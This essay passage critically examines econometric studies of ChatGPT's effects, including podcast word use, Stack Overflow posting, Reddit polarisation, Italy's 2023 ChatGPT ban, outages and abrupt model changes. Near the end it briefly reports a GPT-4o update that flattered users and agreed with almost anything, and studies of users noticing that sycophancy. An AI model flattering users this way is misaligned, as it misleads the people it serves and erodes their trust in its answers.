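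The study doesn't show that using AI reduces sales. If we used the lower target as an instrument and divided the rise in sales by the fall in queries, we would estimate that each extra query reduces a salesperson's monthly sales by about a quarter of a percent. But the target also affected sales by taking up time and threatening a fine, so the exclusion restriction fails. And most of the queries that disappeared were ones nobody had wanted to send. The study measures what happens when an employer relaxes its pressure on staff who already have an assistant, and provides little evidence about what the assistant does for someone who chooses to use it.

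## What can be learned when nobody was held back from the assistant?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day, 30 November 2022. No country had to wait for it the way Australia waited for Change.org's drafting tool, and people chose when to start using it. Difference-in-differences still works in principle, but researchers need a different comparison group. They have tried four substitutes, each of which requires its own assumption.

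| Substitute for an untreated group | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Topics or platforms that ChatGPT affects less | ChatGPT barely touches them, and they would otherwise have changed like the exposed ones |
| A synthetic control | A mix that matched the treated unit before the launch would have gone on matching it |
| The same months of the previous year | Without ChatGPT, both years would have had the same seasonal changes |
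| People who start later | The date on which people start has nothing to do with other changes in their lives |

### Podcasters who say "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words much more often than people did, especially "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people have begun to say these words too. They studied speech because a written "delve" may have been pasted from ChatGPT. For the current version of the study, they trained a program to recognise unscripted conversation and kept the 824,634 podcast episodes that it classified as unscripted.

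Their units are words instead of countries. They measured the share of episodes that contained each word in each month, and built a synthetic control for it out of "donor" words that they treated as unaffected by ChatGPT. Let $Y_{1t}$ be the share of episodes with "delve" in month $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ the share with donor word $j$. The method chooses weights $w_j$ that make the mix track "delve" as closely as possible before the launch:

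$$
\min_{w} \sum_{t < \text{launch}} \Big( Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt} \Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1
$$

The estimated effect in a later month is the gap $Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$. Suppose "delve" appears in 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 percent of episodes in the three months before the launch. One donor appears in 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 percent, and another in 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7 percent. A weighted average with three quarters on the first donor and one quarter on the second matches "delve" exactly in all three months. If a year later that average is 1.2 percent and "delve" is at 1.8 percent, the gap is 0.6 percentage points, which puts "delve" 50 percent above its control.

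Yakura and colleagues matched words by how their use had changed over time rather than by meaning. "Explore" would be a poor comparison for "delve" because people who switch to "delve" may say "explore" less, which would exaggerate the gap between the two.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent above its control between 13 and 18 months after the launch (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 63 percent). The researchers applied the same method to the donor words to judge whether chance could explain this. Only about one in a hundred departed as far from its own control. The rise was 32 percent in education podcasts, 31 percent in business podcasts, and 9 percent in a sample from all categories. In sports podcasts, "delve" fell by 7 percent.

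The rise peaked around the middle of 2024, and in the most recent six months "delve" was 15 percent below its control in science and technology and 35 percent below in the sample from all categories. By then OpenAI had released a newer model to free users, and "delve" had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so some speakers may have started to avoid it.

A single word can become popular for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so results across many words are better evidence. Yakura and colleagues scored 3,535 words by how strongly ChatGPT favors them. Among the 36 highest-scoring words, use of 28 accelerated relative to their controls after ChatGPT's launch, and use of the other 8 slowed. The average acceleration was smaller among words with lower scores. When the researchers repeated the test using each of 28 earlier months as a false launch date, the top words showed no acceleration.

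I would be more cautious about the claim that the speech was spontaneous.

The program that identifies unscripted talk is correct about 90 percent of the time, and an episode counts even if the word occurs only once. An episode would therefore count if the host read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT that contained the word, then chatted freely for an hour. The data also don't show who uses ChatGPT, so the estimate includes people who picked the words up from others.

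A randomised experiment with 496 people makes it more plausible that users absorb the words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that called an object by one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. This shows that people can keep using a chatbot's words for a few minutes after the conversation, but not that they do so for months.

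### Forums that ChatGPT could not easily replace

Programmers used to take their problems to Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four other forums. Two were programming forums, one in Russian and one in Chinese, chosen because OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time.

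Posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Relative to the other forums, posts fell by an average of 15 percent over the six months and were down about 25 percent by the end. Newcomers and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't only replacing beginners' questions.

The researchers call 25 percent a lower bound because some Russians and Chinese reached ChatGPT through private networks, and some mathematicians must have tried it too. If ChatGPT reduced posts on the comparison forums by 5 percent, the true fall on Stack Overflow was about 29 percent, since $0.75 \times 0.95 \approx 0.71$. But the error could go in either direction if the comparison forums would have grown or shrunk differently from Stack Overflow even without ChatGPT. For example, Russia's invasion of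 Ukraine in February 2022 led many Russian programmers to emigrate in the middle of the "before" period.

Stack Overflow had also been losing posts since 2016, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each forum its own trend and repeated the analysis with data from 2019 onwards. The fall remained, and its timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

How ChatGPT caused the 25 percent drop is less clear. On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, Stack Overflow banned answers written by AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a later study which found that the ban made answers longer but reduced participation. The drop therefore includes both programmers who took their questions elsewhere and people whom the ban discouraged. Both are consequences of ChatGPT's arrival, but only the first is evidence of how having an assistant changes where people look for help.

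The decline continued, and by 2025 the site was getting about as few new questions a month as it had in its first year. Researchers could not repeat the comparison now, because current models are good at mathematics and Chinese programmers have capable assistants of their own.

### People who start later

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used the dates on which individuals adopted an assistant. They had desktop browsing records for 1,179,088 Americans in 2022 and 2023, but their estimates use only the 2,041 who were active throughout and adopted an assistant, defined as using one in three consecutive weeks. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare people who had already adopted with people who would adopt later. They left out people who never adopted, who probably differ more from early adopters than later adopters do.

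In the first three weeks, adopters made about 18 more web searches a week than the comparison group, on top of an average of 33. The difference then disappeared. From week 20 onwards, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7 percent. The confidence interval for this fall runs from less than 1 percent to 43 percent.

Padilla and colleagues attribute the early jump mainly to their definition, since nobody can use an assistant three weeks running without being at the computer. But the jump also illustrates the main problem with adoption dates, which is that people start when their needs change. A student who begins a dissertation in January may double her searches from 30 a week to 60, try ChatGPT in February, and go back to 30 after handing in the dissertation in June. Compared with someone who searches 30 times a week all year and adopts in the autumn, she seems to have cut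 her searches by 30 a week, even if ChatGPT replaced none of them.

Economists know this problem from studies of job training. In 1978, Orley Ashenfelter found that people's earnings had dropped just before they entered training programmes. Some of the later recovery would have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstated the effect of the training.

Padilla and colleagues discuss someone who adopts an assistant when starting a new job. They adjust for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which should reflect how busy a person is online. They also argue that few hidden causes would leave searching unchanged for five months and then reduce it. But a university term or a work project could, because it ends months after it begins.

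Their results for education sites make this explanation more likely. Visits to online learning platforms fell by an estimated 124 page requests a week, but the average before adoption was only 56, and visits can't fall below zero. Either the early adopters used these sites much more than the average adopter, or the later adopters' visits rose in the same months. Either way, the two groups were probably at different points in their studies.

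Searches for a website's name offer another check. In 2023 most assistants didn't provide links, so they couldn't replace a search for "reddit" by someone who wanted to go there. Padilla and colleagues report no significant fall in such searches, but their estimate is a fall of 30 percent, which is proportionally larger than the fall in all searches and too imprecise to tell us much. Total browsing hardly changed, which counts against the idea that adopters simply spent less time online but doesn't rule out a change in what they were looking for.

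### The same months a year earlier

Regression to the mean is a more general version of the training problem. If we select people because a noisy measurement was unusually high or low, their next measurement will usually be closer to the average, even if nothing has happened to them. This effect may explain a result about political polarisation.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored the political slant of each comment by its phrases, using speeches in Congress from 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They compared the change in slant around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021. Relative to 2021, liberal-leaning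 users became more liberal after the release and conservative-leaning users became more conservative.

Wang and colleagues determined which way each author leaned by averaging the author's comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021. That period includes all the "before" months of the comparison year, September to November 2021, so they sorted authors partly by the same comments that serve as the baseline.

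Suppose an author's slant in any period is a stable leaning $\mu$ plus noise. Among authors whom this method classes as liberal, the noise during the sorting period was on average negative, say $-n$, because a negative score is what put them in the group. In every other period it averages zero. If ChatGPT has no effect, the estimate is

$$
\underbrace{(\mu - \mu)}_{\text{change in 2022–23}} - \underbrace{\big(\mu - (\mu - n)\big)}_{\text{change in 2021–22}} = -n
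$$

Liberals seem to move left by $n$, and by the same reasoning conservatives seem to move right. Comparing authors only with themselves, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't remove the error, because the noise changes from one period to the next.

The published figures are consistent with this explanation, since they show movement towards the centre in the comparison year and almost none in the ChatGPT year. Positive numbers in the table mean more conservative comments.

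| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23, after ChatGPT | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning, all | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Liberal-leaning, frequent commenters | +0.0021 | −0.0001 | −0.0022 |
| Liberal-leaning, infrequent commenters | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Liberal-leaning, most extreme third | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | −0.0146 |
| Conservative-leaning, all | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
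| Conservative-leaning, frequent commenters | −0.0022 | −0.0003 | +0.0019 |
| Conservative-leaning, infrequent commenters | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |
| Conservative-leaning, most extreme third | −0.0115 | −0.0003 | +0.0112 |

Conservative-leaning authors didn't become more conservative after ChatGPT's release. They moved very slightly the other way.

The differences between groups are also consistent with regression to the mean. Infrequent commenters should regress more, because an average of three comments is noisier than an average of three hundred, and so should people with extreme scores. The measure itself is noisy, because at least half of all comments score exactly zero and an author's label can depend on a phrase or two. For example, someone who complained about gas prices once in October 2021 could be labeled conservative.

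Wang and colleagues argue instead that the estimate is larger for infrequent commenters because they relied more on ChatGPT. Part of their evidence is that comments by infrequent liberal-leaning commenters became 3.1 words longer relative to the year before. But this difference too comes from the comparison year, when the comments became 3.2 words shorter, compared with 0.2 words shorter in the ChatGPT year. Long comments are more likely to contain a political phrase, so sorting people by the phrases they used probably also selected people who were writing unusually long comments in 2021.

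The researchers checked their result by pretending the launch had happened on other dates. Regression to the mean would make the result for each date depend on where the sorting period falls.

| Supposed launch | Where the sorting period falls | Predicted shift for liberal-leaning authors | Published, liberal-leaning | Published, conservative-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (the real date) | Comparison year, before | Left | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
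| One year earlier | Treated year, before | Right | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | Comparison year, after | Right | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm elections, 8 November 2022 | Comparison year, before and after | Little or none | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

Wang and colleagues take the reversed signs of the placebo estimates as evidence that Reddit was not already polarising. But a placebo test should give an estimate near zero, and two of these estimates are about as large as the main result.

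This is a reading of the published tables, not a new analysis of the comments. In the August 2026 version, Wang and colleagues add that they found a deviation from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence. They don't discuss regression to the mean. They could test for it by sorting authors using only comments from June to August 2021, before the comparison year begins. If the estimates then shrink to almost nothing, the original sorting produced them.

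Their other finding, that comments became less hostile, doesn't have this problem, because they didn't sort commenters by hostility. The fall happened in the ChatGPT year itself, but it was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The previous year is also a poor comparison because it had no midterm elections, and people may simply have calmed down once the campaign was over. Hostility fell most among frequent commenters, whom the researchers consider the least likely to have used ChatGPT. They suggest that polite AI comments changed the tone of the forum for everyone, but the end of an election would also affect everyone.

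### Newcomers who look like changed users

Wang and colleagues chose authors who were already active in 2021 to keep out people who joined after ChatGPT's release. This was a good choice because newcomers can change a platform's average even if no individual changes. If 100 established programmers solve 40 percent of problems at the first attempt, and 100 newcomers arrive who solve 60 percent, the average rises to 50 percent, and it looks as though people have started using AI.

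Yao found a subtler version of this on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for patterns that AI help would probably produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and needing fewer attempts overall. The study compared people who entered their first rated contest before 2019 with those who did so after June 2021, when GitHub released the coding assistant Copilot. After ChatGPT's release, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more among the newer users.

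Yao attributes the shift in how programmers practised to who was entering the site. Established users didn't change their habits when ChatGPT came out, but newer users' share of the quarterly records rose from 7 percent to 24 percent.

The newer users were also beginners in the "before" period, and beginners tend to improve anyway. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their careers, the newest users solved almost exactly the same share of problems on their first attempt as those who had joined between 2019 and June 2021, before either tool existed. The gap between the newest and oldest users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer, and there was no gap on the easiest ones. Yao therefore treats the shift as a description of the platform, not as an effect of AI.

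Following the same people over time keeps newcomers out of the average, but those people still gain experience. Comparing newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage accounts for experience, but the two groups may have joined for different reasons. For example, an assistant may attract people who would once have found programming too hard. The platform would then change because of AI, even if the assistant didn't change the habits of anyone already there.

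## What do bans, outages and sudden model changes show?

People rarely choose when they lose access to an assistant, unlike when they start using one. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy until 28 April. Everyone there lost access on the same date, whatever they were working on, so researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who kept ChatGPT and estimate the effect of losing an assistant that many already used.

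### One ban, three answers

Programmers store and share code on GitHub, which keeps a public, dated record of each programmer's activity. Three studies used this record to measure the effect of the ban, and their results differ even on the direction of that effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output by releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. They reported that Italians' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Only about 2.4 percent of programmers published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among people who named an employer or other organisation on their profile.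 About 960 of the Italians did, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over two days. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 10 to about 90 percent, and broader measures of activity showed no significant drop.

A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Losing ChatGPT had no significant effect on output overall. But among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the share who produced something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. One explanation the researchers offer is that ChatGPT had been giving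 less experienced programmers code with errors they couldn't spot.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, and counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes together. Users in Italy produced 6.4 percent less during the ban (95 percent confidence interval, about 2 to 10 percent) and returned to their earlier level once it ended.

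| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period before the ban | 2 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| Period during the ban | 2 working days, then 3 more | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main outcome | Any release that day | Any output that day | Number of contributions a week |
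| Overall effect of the ban | Releases halved for two days | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Smaller fall among newer accounts | More output, more of it accepted | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to time, arguing that four days are too few to show how software work changes. But when they use only the first week of the ban, they find a fall of 8.7 percent, which is larger than the four-week figure. This counts against their explanation, because the other team found no clear drop in roughly the same days.

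The teams also measure activity differently. If a programmer goes from making ten changes on one day to making three on each of two days, their activity rises by Kreitmeir and Raschky's measure and falls by Bonabi and colleagues'. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they use counts, so the difference in measures can explain only part of the gap. One team also defines beginners as the newest half of accounts, and the other as the newest quarter.

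Holidays may matter more, because the ban began in the week before Easter, when the Thursday was a public holiday in most of Spain. Spanish programmers probably did less that week, which would make Italians look more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky's result held when they left out each comparison country in turn, and they found no similar pattern in the week before Easter 2022.

Bonabi and colleagues' estimate is more exposed to this problem. In the weekly results, the fall stands out only in the first and fourth weeks of the ban. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, so many Italians probably took the Monday off too. France, which supplies most of the comparison group, has no holiday that week. The researchers adjust for official working days, but not for extra days that people take off. The size of the fall also depends on the baseline, because Italians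 were slightly more active in February than in March, relative to the comparison group. Measured against only the four weeks before the ban, the fall is about 4 percent. However, Italians' output recovered when the ban ended, which a slow drift would not explain.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's other headline result, that ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing (reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions) by 9.6 percent. Knowledge sharing didn't fall significantly during the ban, and it rose above its earlier level only after access returned, when Italians had the same assistant they had used in March. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that programmers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others, but ChatGPT should have saved them that time before the ban too. Most of the rise comes from the last two weeks of the study, especially 13 to 19 May, when France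 had a public holiday on the Thursday and many people there took the Friday off.

So a fall of a few percent in total output is plausible, but the effect on beginners could go either way.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a tighter comparison, between Italian financial analysts and foreign analysts who covered the same firms. During the ban, the Italians' reports showed fewer signs of AI writing, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. News about a firm reaches both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference, although Italian holidays still could. Unlike the GitHub studies, this one also provides evidence that the ban reduced the use of AI.

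### People who got round the block

Many Italians could keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Over that week, the number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 percent. The search data don't measure how many people got around the ban, and neither figure is specific to programmers.

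Other assistants also remained available, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as people type, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model. Bonabi and colleagues state that programmers had no general-purpose alternative, but they overlook Bing. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as available, but release dates given by Bonabi and colleagues show that neither had launched in the European Union. Bonabi and colleagues tested for switching to Copilot by comparing programming languages it supports with those it doesn't. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others. The researchers read these figures as similar, but the fall would also be smaller in supported languages if some programmers had switched to Copilot.

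Both teams argue that circumvention makes their estimates too small, because some of the people they count as having lost ChatGPT still had it. This holds only if getting round the ban costs nothing. Let $s$ be the share of programmers who stop using ChatGPT and $\beta$ the share of output they lose as a result. Let $v$ be the share who carry on through a VPN and $c$ the share of output that setting it up costs them. Then

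$$
\text{fall in average output} = s\beta + vc
$$

Suppose 30 percent of programmers used ChatGPT before a ban. Half of them stop and lose 10 percent of their output. The other half spend about three hours finding and installing a VPN, which is 20 percent of two working days. Over those two days, average output falls by $0.15 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.5$ percent. Dividing by the 15 percent who stopped gives an estimated effect of 30 percent, three times the true effect. Over four weeks, three hours is only about 2 percent of working time, so average output falls by 1.8 percent and the estimate is 12 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky argued in 2023 that the two-day drop probably came from the time people spent getting around the ban.

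Studying a shorter period after a ban doesn't solve the problem of people using VPNs to get around it. Bonabi and colleagues used the first week as a check because they expected few people to have found a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs jumped that week.

None of the GitHub studies measured how many programmers stopped using ChatGPT, so nobody can convert the effect of losing access into an effect of use. But a rough calculation can help judge whether the 6.4 percent fall in average output is plausible. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. A developer with that gain would lose about 21 percent of their output without the tool. If ChatGPT helped as much, about 30 percent of all the Italian programmers would have had to give it up completely to produce the 6.4 percent fall. That seems high for a four-month-old product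 that people could still reach through a VPN.

Longer-lasting restrictions, such as those on ChatGPT in China, Russia and Iran, may do even less to prevent use. For *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and applied it to preprints, the papers that scientists post before journal review. By August 2023 the program flagged about 22 percent of abstracts from China, compared with 11 percent from countries where ChatGPT was legal. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese rival was open to the public. Bao and colleagues point to a market in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers as a way around the restrictions.

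Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English more than most, so high use in China doesn't prove that the restriction had no effect. Bao and colleagues therefore compared restricted countries only with other Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries. Their results for the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major rival, are less informative. In biology and medicine, the detection program flagged about 3 percent of abstracts in those weeks, but it had flagged about 2 percent before ChatGPT existed, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. There was so little real use to detect that the restrictions could have stopped most of it without producing a significant difference.

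A legal restriction is a poor instrument if it doesn't reduce chatbot use. This is a problem for any study that treats Chinese or Russian users as people without ChatGPT, as the Stack Overflow comparison partly did. It also affects comparisons of whole countries, such as the one GitHub (2024) describes of how access to ChatGPT changed coding activity. Scientists may be unusual, though, because they have a strong reason to publish in English and need only a few minutes of access to polish an abstract. The restriction may still deter people who would otherwise open a chatbot ten times a day for small tasks.

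### An hour or two without ChatGPT

Outages stop ChatGPT without warning and usually in every country at once, so researchers have to compare outage hours with similar hours on other days. They have mostly studied share trading, because stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading fell during outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news. Singapore Management University, where Cheng and Lin work, puts the drop at about 6 percent over eight major outages between February and August 2023.

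Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied trades by private investors during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. The design matches each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval, for the same share, on the previous five trading days. With $K$ outages, and ignoring the control variables, the estimate is

$$
\hat\beta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\bar Y_{k,0} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\bar Y_{k,-d}\Big)
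$$

where $\bar Y_{k,0}$ is average trading during outage $k$ and $\bar Y_{k,-d}$ is average trading at the same time of day $d$ trading days earlier. This removes permanent differences between companies and the usual rhythm of the trading day. The volume of private investors' trades was 5.6 percent lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3 percent lower.

The data contain 1.56 million observations but only 21 outages, which lasted about 35 trading hours in total. As with the Change.org petitions, a large number of observations doesn't protect the estimate from one unusual event. The outage of 20 March 2023 makes up about a tenth of those hours. Its comparison days are in the week of 13 March, the first after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when trading was unusually heavy. If trading on the 20th was 20 percent lower only because the panic had eased, that one outage would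 account for nearly 2 of the 5.6 percentage points.

The same bank failure could also affect the study's finding that share prices moved about 9 percent less during outages, with the largest drop in movements common to the whole market. The study concludes that ChatGPT leads investors to trade alike. But prices across the market also move a lot in the week after a bank failure, which would make the following Monday look calm by comparison.

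As a placebo test, Xiaoxue He pretended that each outage had happened a day earlier. The placebo effects weren't statistically significant, but they were negative, like the real ones. They were 1.3 and 1.6 times their standard errors, compared with 2.3 and 2.4 for the real effects. This is only mildly reassuring. Dropping each outage in turn would be a more useful check.

More specific outcomes make better evidence. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research on whether private investors traded in the direction an AI reading of the news would suggest. They began to do so soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped during outages. A quiet afternoon might reduce trading, but it wouldn't obviously change which news investors respond to. Researchers can also compare investors who rely on AI with those who don't during the same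 outage, which controls for anything that affects the whole market. *Generative AI and Asset Management* uses outages to test whether AI explains why hedge funds that adopted it earn higher returns than others.

Some outages happen because too many people want to use a service. GitHub blamed a new peak in traffic for an outage of over seven hours, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. If ChatGPT fails on days when people are unusually busy, comparing those days with ordinary ones understates how much the outage reduced activity. For example, a burst of market news could overload ChatGPT just as investors are trading more. OpenAI's reports give the cause of 11 of the 21 outages. Some of these were software bugs and database faults, which have no obvious link to share trading. Others were power failures at a cloud provider's data centre, which could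 also interrupt a trading app and so reduce trading for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Investors can also switch to a rival during an outage, so the estimates measure the effect of losing ChatGPT when other assistants are available. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that uses outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hours when two of these assistants fail together would show more clearly what people do without any assistant, but such hours may be rare.

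Even a perfect outage study measures only the effects of a brief interruption. If an investor waits an hour and then places the same trade, the study counts that trade as missing, though it was only delayed. Comparing whole days would show how much of the drop is postponement, although the effect of a two-hour outage is hard to detect in a day's total. Outage studies can't measure changes that take months, such as losing a skill or a friend.

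### When the assistant changes overnight

Sudden changes to the assistant itself are also natural experiments, and three of them drew strong reactions.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. In late March it restored the old version for people who had joined before 1 February. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days after protests, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

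Published studies of these changes mostly examine what people wrote about them. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become a different being and mourned the old one. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and found that some people depended on it for work while others had grown attached to it. Posts like these show that some people were upset, but not how many, because satisfied users have little reason to post.

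Posts are also a poor record of when an assistant changed. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, used search terms related to flattery to collect 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. One user recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although OpenAI released its best-known flattering update in April and withdrew it before May. The collection also starts too late to compare posts from before and after that update.

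With usage records, a researcher could measure how long people talked to the assistant before and after each change. But a drop in use could have two causes. People may value the new version less, or they may be reacting to the loss of something familiar. Newcomers help to separate the two, because they never knew the old version. Let $F$ be the lasting effect of removing a feature and $L_t$ the reaction to losing it, $t$ weeks after the change. If both groups value the feature equally,

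$$
\text{change among existing users} = F + L_t
$$

$$
\text{newcomers after the change} - \text{newcomers before it} = F
$$

Suppose a companion app removes a feature, and existing users cut their time in the app from 10 hours a week to 4. Newcomers spend 7 hours a week in their first month if they join before the removal, and 5 if they join after it. The missing feature then accounts for 2 hours of the 6-hour drop among existing users, and the other 4 are a reaction to the loss. If that reaction fades, existing users should settle at about 8 hours a week.

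This is a strong assumption. People who stayed with Replika for years probably liked erotic role-play more than the average newcomer did, so some of those 4 hours may reflect the feature itself. The mix of newcomers also changes, because people who want the feature go elsewhere once the news spreads. Comparing people who joined in the days just before the change with those who joined just after reduces this second problem but leaves a small sample.

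Outages are another way to gauge how people react to losing an assistant, because the same assistant comes back afterwards. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of the ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and describes both emotional attachment and practical reliance. If a few hours without an assistant distressed people as much as a switch to a new model, the new model's personality would be a less convincing explanation for distress after the switch. But people who expect an assistant back within hours may react quite differently from people who think it is gone for good.

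The flattering update would be especially hard to study. It began on a Friday and lasted about four days, so a researcher would have to compare it with other weekends. Any harm from months of flattery would be unlikely to appear in that time. Users were soon sharing absurd examples, and some people must have opened ChatGPT out of curiosity, so extra use that weekend could reflect that as well as a taste for flattery. OpenAI has better evidence, because it tried the update on a small group of users before release and later said that they seemed to like it.

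OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o two weeks ahead and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Those users had already gone back to it after the sudden switch to GPT-5 in August, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a typical user would respond. The August switch reached far more people, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in accuracy, speed and tone, so studying it wouldn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

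### Losing an assistant is not the reverse of getting one

Bonabi and colleagues observed a 6.4 percent fall when Italians lost ChatGPT, and describe it as a 6.4 percent gain from having access. Studying a sudden loss instead of gradual adoption reduces selection bias, but it also means the study measures the effect of losing access rather than gaining it.

Let $Y(h,d)$ be a person's output, where $h=1$ if they had an assistant in the past and $d=1$ if they have one now. The gain from getting an assistant for the first time is $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$. The loss when it disappears is $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$. The two differ by

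$$
\text{loss} - \text{gain} = \underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{practice with the assistant}} + \underbrace{Y(0,0)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{cost of having relied on it}}
$$

Suppose a programmer who has never had an assistant completes 10 tasks a week. With one, she completes 12 a week in the first month and 13 a week after a year, once she knows how to use it. When she loses access to it, she completes 9 a week, because she has forgotten some commands and organised her work around the assistant. Her output rose by 2 tasks a week when she first got the assistant, but falls by 4 when she loses it.

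People who lose access to an assistant can do substantially worse than if they had never had it. In an experiment in Turkish high schools, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students solved more practice problems, but when they took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. If an assistant teaches people something that lasts, they do better after losing it than if they had never had it, and their performance can fall by less when they lose it than it rose when they got it.

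People can also wait out a temporary ban. Italians who expected ChatGPT to return within weeks could postpone the tasks that needed it, whereas people who expect to lose it permanently must learn to do without it or find a replacement. Volunteers paid by researchers to give up an assistant also know when they will get it back and can plan accordingly.

The alternatives to an assistant may also have got worse since people started using one. A programmer who loses an assistant today would find far fewer people to help on Stack Overflow than one who lost ChatGPT in 2023. Losing the assistant would therefore set the programmer back more today, even if their own skills had not changed.

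Italy's ban and the outages are mainly useful to a company whose staff already use an assistant and which is considering paying for a backup, because they show what is lost when an assistant becomes unavailable. They are less useful to a company deciding whether to give staff their first assistant, which needs to know how much it would gain.

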